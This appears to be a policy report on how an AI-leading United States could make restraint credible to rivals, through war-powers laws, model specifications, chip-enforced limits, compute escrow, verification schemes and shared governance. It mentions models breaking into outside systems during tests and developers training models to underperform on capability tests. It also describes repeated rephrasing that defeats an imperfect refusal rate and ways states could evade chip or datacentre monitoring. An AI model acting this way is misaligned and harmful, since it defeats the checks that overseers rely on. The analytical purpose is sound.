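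Power therefore made assurances less believable, as the theory of commitment problems predicts, and a good record more than offset this. But the effects were small. The record accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and respondents placed even a China that had kept its word for five years only at the middle of the scale. Regional superiority is also much less frightening than an AI preponderance. Cebul and colleagues add that a good record mainly reduces uncertainty about a state's intentions. It solves the commitment problem only if the state values its reputation so highly that it would not gain from breaking the promise.

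A second experiment separated the effect of breaking a promise from the effect of the aggressive behaviour that usually comes with it. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, told 1,515 American adults in May 2024 that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup. Half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. This information lowered belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by 0.16 points.

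If other publics react in the same way, the United States would lose more credibility with its rivals than with its partners by breaking its word. That larger penalty ought to strengthen a promise to China. But respondents were about as willing to work with the offending government as before, and China did not suffer more than Japan on any of Takei's other measures. A leader that expected to lose some trust but keep its trade might still break its promise.

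### Whether voters would punish a broken promise

Neither experiment tested democracy itself. For democracy to make a promise to an adversary more believable, American voters would have to punish a president for breaking it, and the adversary would have to expect them to.

Evidence is mixed on whether voters punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint. Takei reviews two survey experiments in which people disapproved of a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, but also a later replication that failed to reproduce one of the results. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish such a breach if it seemed to benefit the United States. The most worrying breach would also look the most successful. A president who disarmed China within hours and without losing a soldier might well be popular, even though voters turn against long wars with many casualties.

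Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 American adults to imagine a foreign leader who threatened an American military base and then backed down. Respondents expected the leader's approval among his own people to be 27 percentage points lower in a democracy, and 30 points lower in a dictatorship, than if he had made no threat. The gap between the two could easily be due to chance. Respondents also found the threat about equally believable from either kind of government. The study concerned threats, so it is only indirect evidence about promises of restraint, but it gives no sign that people facing a democracy expect its leader to lose more public approval for going back on his word.

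Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data on real crises that scholars had most often used to show that democracies make more effective threats. They called the evidence "surprisingly weak", partly because the data contained few successful democratic threats. One explanation is that elections alone do not make threats credible. A statistical study described on the LSE's blog found that democratic leaders have no credibility advantage without both a strong opposition and wide public access to the media, because otherwise voters never hear about the failures they are supposed to punish. The United States has both, but neither helps much when the opposition is not allowed to discuss a programme and reporters cannot find it.

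A rival can also accept that democracies are good at signaling their intentions and still fear the United States. *Knowing Intentions*, a preprint based on surveys in the United States and China, separates an observer's view of how well a government can signal from the observer's prior belief about how aggressive it is. Chinese officials who already think that Washington wants to keep their country down would see its open debates as reliable evidence of hostility, and much of what members of Congress say about China would confirm their belief.

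A change of leaders can also undermine a promise. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme after the Bush administration assured him that it would not press for his removal. In 2011 the Obama administration joined the air campaign that helped to overthrow him. Autocracies have this problem too. Otto von Bismarck spent years persuading Europe that the new Germany had no further ambitions, and his successors squandered that reputation. But a democracy replaces its leaders on a known schedule, so a rival knows in advance when the leader who made a promise might leave office.

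### What the law says about leaving

A promise written into law should survive an election better than one made in a speech. The American Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but it sets no procedure for leaving one. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Later presidents have left treaties on their own authority. They can drop agreements that never went to the Senate even more easily, as Trump did with the Iran deal.

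Congress has tried to slow treaty withdrawals. A 2019 law required 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States began to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In May 2020 the Trump administration notified the other members that it was withdrawing, without waiting the 120 days, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

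The most ambitious attempt is a section of the defence policy act of December 2023. It forbids the president to suspend or end American membership of NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bans government spending on an unauthorised exit. Its main sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became Trump's secretary of state.

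The act makes it harder for a president to formally leave NATO on his own, but may not make it impossible. He could claim that the Constitution gives him the decision, and the courts might again decline to rule or find that nobody had the right to sue. The act also leaves him free to stay in NATO but do very little for it, for example by withdrawing troops or saying that he would not defend an ally. Partners still gain something, because an attempt to leave would start a public fight in which many Americans would support them.

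A rival would gain much less from a similar law about AI. The NATO section passed because the alliance has supporters in both parties, and a promise to China would start with hardly any. China would also fear a surprise attack more than a formal withdrawal, and a government planning such an attack has no reason to give notice that it is leaving the treaty that forbids it.

### Laws against a surprise attack

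Patell and Guest therefore propose changes to the rules on using force. They are mainly concerned with a first strike, by which they mean an attack, nuclear or not, intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

Only Congress can declare war, but presidents regularly use force without asking it. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless it approves. The Obama administration avoided the 60-day limit in Libya by arguing that its bombing did not amount to "hostilities". The Trump administration said that its 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense, and that it did not need approval to bomb Iran in 2025.

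A new law could require the president to consult Congress, or get its approval, before using force against a foreign state. Consultation would give members a chance to object and make it more embarrassing to ignore them. But the law's effect would depend heavily on its wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack using software and drones in a single night might meet neither condition. Congress did not pass that bill or the more demanding ones that followed.

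Requiring approval by a public vote would reassure China most, because it would destroy the surprise that a first strike depends on. For the same reason, no president is likely to accept the requirement without an exception for self-defence, and that exception could be wide. The administration justified the strikes on Iran partly as the defence of another country, and a president could describe an attack on China as the defence of Taiwan or Japan.

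A president could also avoid the war powers rules by acting in secret. American law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees of both houses after approving an operation and before it starts. There are three exceptions:

- In "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only eight senior members of Congress.
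- He can give no advance notice at all, provided that he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay.
- After 180 days he can keep the full committees uninformed by telling the eight that the circumstances continue.

In 1986 Ronald Reagan waited ten months to tell Congress about secret arms sales to Iran. Patell and Guest suggest replacing the requirement for "timely" notice with a fixed deadline, removing the 180-day exception, and informing the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation might amount to a use of force. These changes would make it harder for a few officials to start an AI attack without anyone else in government knowing. The committees could still only object to a covert action, not forbid it in advance, and notice would not help the country attacked if the deadline fell after the attack.

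The weapons themselves could be secret too. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs, and the defense secretary can waive normal reporting to Congress on some of them. Details then go only to the leaders of the defense and intelligence committees and a few of their staff. The proposal is to end such waivers for weapons derived from AI, either by changing Pentagon policy or, more firmly, by amending the law. More legislators would then know what the military was building and could refuse to fund it. China would still not know, because the legislators could not repeat what they had learned. Beijing would have to trust that they were watching and would object.

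The last option is a no-first-strike policy, which the president could set out in a national security memorandum or the military could write into its standing rules of engagement. It would give officers a reason to question an order to strike first and critics a clear text to quote. But the next president could cancel it in a day, perhaps secretly. It also would not cover coercion, because a state with a decisive advantage might get what it wanted only by threatening a strike. Americans themselves have reason to doubt this kind of declaration from a rival. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that China's recent nuclear buildup has cast doubt on the policy.

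Some of these steps could alarm a rival. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote special rules for weapons designed by AI, foreign intelligence services would ask whether it had such weapons. Patell and Guest accept this risk for the secret programmes because the signal would be fairly weak evidence of a decisive advantage. They are more cautious about revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons because they think doing so could speed up the competition.

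The laws would probably work best together. A president who had to consult Congress, inform several committees and override a published policy would need many more people to stay silent. That would lower the chance of a reckless attack by one small group, which is useful whatever China thinks. The laws would do little to prevent an attack that Congress supported.

### When power concentrates at home

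These checks work only if Congress, the courts and the voters keep their power over the president as AI advances. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to defeat a foreign superpower cannot also assume this. A system strong enough to overcome the Chinese military would give whoever controlled it a similar advantage over everyone else in the United States. The controller might be a company, the head of a project or one part of the security establishment. A coup would be much more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people.

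In 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, described how AI could help someone seize power. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced those helpers would remove this obstacle if the systems obeyed one leader, if someone had secretly built loyalty into them, or if only a small group could use the most capable ones.

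The promise could lose its value even without a coup. Audience costs work because presidents need votes, taxes, staff and soldiers. A president who could fight and govern with far fewer people would have less to fear from their disapproval, so the penalty for breaking a promise would shrink at home just as it was shrinking abroad. Partners would also lose voice opportunities, because lobbying a Senate committee would be useless if the committee no longer decided anything.

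A race would make this worse, because the developers would have to work fast and in secret, which Katzke and Futerman think leaves no room for public oversight. As a remedy, the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, which they compare to soldiers refusing illegal orders. Such rules written into models are a technical guarantee, and outsiders would need a way to check them.

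The argument assumes a decisive military advantage, which the nuclear evidence makes doubtful. It also weakens if several companies hold systems of similar quality or if progress takes years, because Congress and the courts could then use the same tools as the president. But a promise of restraint matters most if the advantage is decisive, and in that case the argument is hard to answer. A rival that feared American AI enough to consider attacking would have little reason to expect Congress to restrain its use.

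### What the United States has promised so far

Statements by the American government and company leaders make a promise of restraint harder to believe. An executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how the administration treated safeguards as a threat to American leadership, threatened to leave international AI agreements and pressed its allies to regulate less. "Dominance" may mean only market share and better products, but Chinese officials cannot safely assume that. Katzke and Futerman cite the hope of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed, as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry.

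In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump was to choose someone to oversee it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Even if every company complied, the accord would limit what the companies do, not what the government does with their systems, so it could ease a rival's fear of an accident but not its fear of being dominated.

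Earlier that month, Trump had described a different safeguard, which Axios quotes in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. A foreign government could plainly conclude from his statement that American restraint depends on who is president.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither an incident channel nor a series of meetings limits what either country may do with AI.

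Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, since an aggressive government can offer them as easily as a restrained one. They still see regular meetings as useful, because officials can find out whether the other side believes them before it acts on its doubts, and can negotiate stronger commitments. Meetings that continue under a new president also give evidence about his aims, which an earlier promise cannot. On the incident channel, each side could at least tell the other that a failure in a datacentre was not the start of an attack.

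The clearest recent test of self-binding involved a company, Anthropic, which promised in 2023 not to train more powerful models unless its safety measures were adequate for them. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Anthropic had paused alone, it would have lost ground to firms that had promised nothing, and because it had written the rule itself, it could change it without anyone's permission.

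Anthropic still exercises some restraint. In August 2026 it said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. But outsiders can no longer count on such a pause when competition is close. A state with a dominant lead in AI would face less competitive pressure and could more easily keep its word, as Ikenberry's theory predicts. The United States leads by only months, which puts it in roughly the position Anthropic was in when it changed its policy.

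## Technical and material guarantees, and how a rival could check them

A law or company policy restrains the people who made it only while they leave it in place. Several proposals therefore build the limit into a machine, or put something valuable where the leader would lose it by attacking. Patell and Guest discuss five measures. American AI models could be instructed to respect other states' sovereignty, and the chips that run them could enforce limits. The United States could also let another country hold valuable American assets, build weapons that fire only after an attack, or arrange for its own key assets to shut down if it struck first. Patell and Guest call the last three speculative and think it very unlikely that Washington would agree to any of them today.

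### Models that refuse

A model specification is a developer's written description of how its AI should behave. Developers train their models to follow it, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and, jointly with China, in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. If developers wrote the same principle into their specifications, their models ought to decline when an officer asks them to plan the destruction of China's power grid.

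The model's refusal is the only protection, and the leader controls the model. Anyone who holds the weights can cheaply retrain a model to drop its refusals, so China would need to know that the original model followed the sovereignty rule and that nobody had made a copy that did not. Patell and Guest suggest that the government publish its procedure for changing specifications, audit any removal of the rule, and let few people use models without it. Like the proposed laws on first strikes, these measures would mean that more officials had to know about a planned attack, but a later government could repeal them.

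Even a sincere government could not be sure its models would obey. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests, though neither company had intended the break-ins. A small failure rate is enough to defeat a guarantee. If a model refused a forbidden request 99 times in 100, and each attempt was independent, an operator who rephrased the request 500 times would have a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

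Writing sovereignty into specifications would still make the American position public, and critics would notice if a developer removed it. This has some value for partners, who mostly want early warning of a change in policy, but a rival that fears for its survival needs the rule to hold even when the government most wants to break it.

### Chips that enforce limits

Guarantees can also be built into chips, which are harder to alter than models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor. Without revealing the model, it could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that training the model took less than a certain amount of computing. It could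 also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds a limit or requiring several states to approve a large one.

If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase the secret keys it uses to sign its statements. It could also blow microscopic fuses inside the AI chip and ruin it. The processor would block the chip unless its owner installed regular updates, perhaps every three months. A state that broke an agreement could keep its chips but would soon be unable to run them, unless it controlled the updates itself.

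Much therefore depends on who writes the chips' rules. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states write them. If Washington wrote them, it could relax them in the next update, and China would have little reason to feel safer. If updates needed Chinese approval, the limit would bind the United States, but Beijing could disrupt American computing by withholding consent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a milder arrangement in which chips need a periodic licence to keep running. A small set of American chips would issue the licences, and China would monitor those chips' communications, so it could see every licence but not refuse one.

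Nobody has built such devices securely enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes them as conceptual and recommends licences and simpler limits on how chips connect to one another in the meantime. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Petrie and Aarne, also examines ways to retrofit existing chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years.

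Deciding what the chips should forbid is also hard. Petrie and colleagues concede that nobody can easily list every dangerous capability in advance, and that a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of its abilities. If the devices went into drones, an army might swap them out when war began. A cap on total computing is much easier to define, but it would hold back medical research as well as weapons. It would also limit the United States' lead, which restraint was meant to preserve while reassuring others.

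### Computing power as a hostage

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable until the owner has met its obligations. An AI leader could deposit assets with a neutral country and lose them if it attacked a rival. The assets would serve as the refundable deposit from the signalling game, and in principle the parties could make the deposit as large as they liked.

Money is the simplest deposit but a poor one because, like a fine, it would matter less as AI made its owner richer. A trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of current annual US output, but it would be 0.3 per cent if the economy grew tenfold. The United States would also want the money back eventually. If it were returned after ten years, an aggressive leader could wait until then to attack.

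Patell and Guest consider several fixes. The deposit could grow with the economy. The refund could come due a fixed number of years after AI reached some agreed level, which would give a rival time to catch up or negotiate. The leader could also deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, though a government ready to destroy a rival seems unlikely to hold back to avoid losing them.

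Their most promising candidate is computing power. The United States would install a large share of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. Because it could still use the chips, it could leave them there indefinitely, with no set return date. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

Chips should also keep their value better than money, since an economy made richer by AI would use them for much of its work. As an invented example, suppose dominance is worth 25 to an aggressive leader today, all its computing power is worth 100, and both values double every year. The leader can deposit 30 in money or place 30 per cent of its computing power abroad.

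| Time | Value of dominance | Money on deposit | Chips abroad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Today | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| After one year | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| After two years | 100 | 30 | 120 |

After about three months the money is worth less than dominance and no longer deters an attack, while the chips still do. But the leader has to keep the foreign share constant by sending new chips abroad as the old ones become obsolete. If building its new datacentres at home reduced the foreign share to 20 per cent, the chips abroad would be worth only 40 after a year, and the guarantee would fail. It would also fail if the value of dominance grew faster than the value of computing power.

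The leader might also take the chips back by force. If it had a one-in-three chance of recovering them intact, its expected loss today would fall from 30 to 20, which is less than it could gain by attacking. If the chance were one in two, the leader would have to place half its computing power abroad for the expected loss to deter an attack. A country strong enough to overwhelm China could probably overwhelm a small host too. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once.

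That reply depends on the host's courage as well as its equipment. Its government would have to wreck the property of a superpower that had just shown it was willing to attack, and many countries able to run large datacentres depend on the United States for their defence. The United States would also need to trust the host, which could threaten to seize the chips in a dispute unrelated to the promise. Even prompt seizure would not undo any work the chips had already done, such as helping to design the weapons used in the attack.

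### Weapons that wait and penalties that do not

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. Sensors and software would keep such a weapon locked until they detected enemy aggression, so it could not be used for a first strike. The nearest existing device is the electronic lock on American nuclear weapons, which prevents unauthorised firing. That lock restrains individual officers, but the military as a whole can still use the weapons.

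An active shield needs software to detect whether an attack has begun, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. The owner could fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and a rival could conceal a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would also favour tests that it secretly knew how to beat. A rule about location is easier to agree on because the weapon only has to determine its own location. In one of Patell and Guest's examples, an American Minuteman III missile disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. But such a missile could not retaliate against that rival either, so the rule makes more sense for weapons outside the nuclear deterrent.

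Active shields would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and China would need to know that the United States was not building replacements without locks. Patell and Guest argue that even an incomplete guarantee would help if American defences were likely to succeed and an American first strike was likely to fail.

Some purely defensive weapons make a first strike more likely to succeed. A missile defence that fires only at incoming missiles fits the idea of an active shield, but Hendrycks and colleagues list it among the routes to a strategic monopoly. Even with a lock on each American weapon, China would still have to judge what all of them could do together.

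Automatic degradation would leave the leader's weapons usable but penalise a first strike. On credible evidence of a strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of the leader's assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest give the simple example of a switch that cuts the power to important military datacentres. The penalty would not depend on a foreign government being willing to act, and the assets could stay in the leader's own country.

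The precedent they cite is the "snapback" clause of the Iran nuclear deal, which the Security Council adopted in Resolution 2231 in 2015. Any participant could notify the Council of significant non-performance. The earlier United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue Iran's sanctions relief. Because the vote was on continuing the relief, a single Western veto could end it, and Iran's friends on the Council could not veto the return of sanctions.

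The snapback clause in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which was meant to restore UN sanctions automatically, had a mixed record. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, most Security Council members replied that it had lost the right by leaving the deal two years earlier. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China denied that this had any legal force. Even an automatic penalty needed states to carry it out. The clause was also designed to penalise Iran, the weaker party, and the United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the deal. An equivalent for AI would have to penalise the strongest state.

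A power switch would not depend on other governments for enforcement, but a false alarm could disable American military datacentres during a crisis. A rival might forge evidence to set off a false alarm. A human override would reduce this danger, but it would also give an aggressive leader a way to escape the penalty. The heavier the penalty, the more certain the United States would want to be that nobody could trigger it by fraud.

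### Successors and ordinary research

A limit on one model, chip or weapon does not cover its replacement. This matters more for AI than for most weapons because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A developer could try to make each system refuse to work on a successor unless the successor had the same limit. But if a single generation failed to pass it on, later ones would lack it too. If this worked, nobody could remove the limit, which would make it harder for developers to correct a model whose aims turned out to be wrong. Patell and Guest warn that the same technique could fix malicious principles in place as easily as respect for sovereignty.

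Ordinary research creates another gap. A model that refuses to design weapons might still help invent better batteries, sensors and materials, which engineers could use in drones or submarine detectors without asking the model for anything forbidden. To close the gap, developers would have to stop their models from helping with much useful science. Few governments would accept that after spending so much on them.

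Escrow and automatic penalties are less exposed to this problem, because they punish an attack no matter how the leader obtained its weapons. A leader could combine them with technical limits, which would make an attack harder while the penalties made it less attractive. In either case, the rival would need to check whether the leader had complied.

### What a rival would have to find out

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking declared uses of AI and ruling out undeclared ones. A verifier would have to establish four things:

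- Declared models and their outputs really came from the training, data and code that the developer reported.
- Those models have the properties that the agreement requires.
- Known datacentres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
- No large hidden datacentres or collections of chips exist.

A cheater will choose whichever of these the verifier is worst at checking. If China had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a false report about a known datacentre but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, its overall chance of catching a careful American violation would be about 20 per cent, and better tests of declared models would not raise it.

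The proposed methods cover activity on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months, which includes training the most capable models. They may not cover a single attack with a finished model, which could need far less computing power. Verifiers also need a rule they can test. Inspectors could check whether a model scored below a certain level on a test of hacking ability, but not whether a country was keeping a general promise not to threaten another country's survival.

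Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, any of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Method | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Some features exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | They need more development, and the strongest versions require redesigned equipment |
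| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | They have unsolved technical problems, and small violations could fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to the verifier | They could start soon, but violators may employ only loyal staff |
| Interviews | Verifiers question employees and look for inconsistencies | They could start soon, but employees may lie convincingly |
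| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | States already do this, but others cannot easily confirm the findings |

Security features inside the chip would give the clearest view of what it is doing, but their record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high official certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid much of this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them for security alone.

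Verification methods that rely on people work better when a project needs many of them, as large AI projects do. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. These numbers could fall as AI does more of the work, although people would still have to build and maintain the datacentres. If the United States made a promise to China, American employees would also need legal permission to report their country's secret projects to a foreign or international body. Without it, they might face prosecution for espionage. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, which might make the contact easier for both sides to accept.

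A verifier could look for hidden datacentres by following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips already sold would be harder to trace. Satellites might find a large building and its power supply, but not a disguised or underwater site. Nuclear inspection offers some guidance, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools one by one for this purpose. For example, the agency checks the design of new facilities during construction so that nobody can add a secret room. But it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than its own inspectors.

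### How soon checks could be ready

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed estimates of readiness in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could not verify rules on datacentre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. By their estimate, states can verify rules on weapons that use AI only to a very limited extent now, and could still do so only to a limited extent after those five years. The main obstacles are political, because armies do not want rivals examining their equipment. This is a problem for active shields, which would need such examinations more than any of the other devices.

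They also estimate that engineers could design and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, while new security features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about both. They expect that a state could evade these methods until researchers have solved a long list of problems and experts have tried hard to defeat the results. The estimates are compatible because a device can be installed well before anyone has good reason to rely on it against a great power.

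Some of the basic technology already works between organisations that want to cooperate. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit. They inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. They used confidential computing, in which a chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. Harack thinks regulators could use the method widely now for commercial models. He doubts that it would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to defeat it, because its designers never intended it to.

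If AI progress compounds within months, five years is a long time to wait for a reliable check. The United States would have to start building the verification system while its lead was still modest and many officials saw no need for one. If China could verify the promise only after the US lead had become overwhelming, the verification would come too late to influence China's decision about whether to act first.

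### Inspection without exposing the weights

Openness also puts the leader's secrets at risk. To check a model thoroughly, a verifier needs its weights, training data and code, which are also what a thief would most want. In 1946 inspection mainly threatened Soviet secrets, because the United States already had the bomb. With AI, the leader has the most to hide, and a state that copied its model could end the lead that inspections were meant to make tolerable to rivals.

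Each guarantee creates a different way to steal models or data. Chips in a foreign datacentre have to hold the weights of any model they run, so a host that seized the chips might get the model too. Network taps can read traffic only if it is unencrypted or the verifier has the key. Monitoring devices could contain hidden parts for spying, and human inspectors remember what they see. Even a power meter can leak data because, according to Harack and colleagues, someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it even when it uses confidential computing.

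Their proposed solution is a neutral datacentre that both sides would help to build and guard. It would work in five steps:

1. The leader runs its models in its own datacentre. Equipment that both sides have inspected produces a cryptographic commitment for the data, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The rival receives the codes and keeps them.
3. The leader later sends the data in encrypted form to the neutral datacentre. If the data match the codes, the rival knows that they are genuine.
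4. The rival's tests run on the data inside the neutral datacentre. The leader cannot see the tests, so it cannot train a model just to pass them.
5. Only the results leave the building.

The small size of the results protects the model. A pass or fail is one bit, while a model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains eight trillion bits. Even a million such tests would reveal at most a million bits. If a test needed more judgement, an AI system could carry out the inspection and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human inspector.

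The neutral datacentre would be an attractive target, because the leader's most valuable secrets would pass through it. In 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that experts did not believe any civilian AI datacentre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. The scheme also works badly for AI systems that use the internet, since they can send or receive information while they run. Many of the systems that would worry a rival most, such as those able to hack foreign networks, use the internet. The tests also take place after the computing they examine, so they might reveal a surprise attack only once it was over.

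Cruder checks would expose much less. Harack and colleagues consider total power readings far safer than detailed ones, and Baker and colleagues say a list of datacentres is less sensitive than a record of the work done in them. Such a list could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Counting chips and measuring their total power use would give China a fair idea of how much computing the United States was doing, though not what it was for.

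## Sharing control and benefits with other states

Inspectors can tell a foreign government what the leader is doing with its AI, but this gives that government no influence over it. Several proposals would offer other states votes, access to the best models or a share of the income. In return, those states would accept American leadership and keep supplying what it depends on. These proposals were designed mainly for partners, and they are the closest AI equivalent of the post-1945 bargain that Ikenberry describes.

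### Plans for an allied project

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed an early version of the idea in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Member states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting these rules. Each government would write its own regulations, companies would keep their model weights, and there would be no common laboratory. Members would gain mainly from reliable access to chips and AI services. Little would bind the United States to the arrangement except its need for allies' help with the export controls.

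The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. In the nuclear bargain that followed, most states accepted inspections and agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs and promised only to negotiate about disarmament. That bargain limited the countries that received the technology far more than those that supplied it, and a chip bargain could easily do the same.

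In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies train the largest models together. He compares this to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the costs and received different levels of access. The partners would start with a pilot project and increase their investment in stages, eventually to hundreds of billions of dollars. Chipmakers might later sell their best chips only to the project, so private developers would have to join it or build smaller models.

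Belfield thinks allies would be unlikely to get votes, because the American government would not risk being blocked or outvoted. It would consult them and then decide. The datacentres would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Allies could use the models over the internet, or licensed organisations in their countries could hold copies of the weights under supervision, much as power stations hold enriched uranium. If allies disliked an American decision, they could withdraw their money, staff and supplies.

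The F-35 programme shows the limits of that threat. Turkey was a partner and made more than 900 parts for the aircraft. After Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system, the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 and paid to move their production elsewhere. An ally that made the only machines capable of producing advanced chips would be much harder to replace, but the leader would have a strong incentive to try.

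### What Intelsat's votes controlled

Intelsat, which ran the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents, gave partners formal votes over a technology that the United States dominated. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) recommends it as a precedent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but it chose a joint one largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory.

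Hadshar and MacAskill put the initial American share of the votes at 60.1 per cent. The 1964 treaty, printed in the British Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0. The difference affects whether the United States could have lost its majority. Later members could receive up to 17 per cent of the votes between them, which would shrink everyone else's share in proportion. An initial share of 61.0 per cent could fall no lower than 50.6 per cent (61.0 × 0.83), while one of 60.1 could have fallen to 49.9.

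Intelsat's governing committee made most decisions unanimously. When members disagreed, the United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but on 14 kinds of decision it needed another 12.5 votes from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the European members could block a decision if they all opposed it. On some urgent matters, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay the United States but could not stop it if the other three countries took its side.

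These rules were temporary. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, capped any one member at 40 per cent of the votes on the new board of governors.

| | 1964 rules | 1971 rules |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61.0 per cent, with a floor of about 50.6 | At most 40 per cent |
| Votes needed for important decisions | The American votes plus 12.5 more | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
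| Whether the United States could block them | Yes, alone | Only with three other governors, even at 40 per cent |
| Notice needed to leave | Three months | Three months |

The last way to pass a decision weakened the American position more than the cap did. With 40 per cent of the vote, the United States could always block a two-thirds majority. But a proposal also passed if all but three governors voted for it, no matter how many votes those three had. On a board of 20, the United States and two allies could lose to the other 17.

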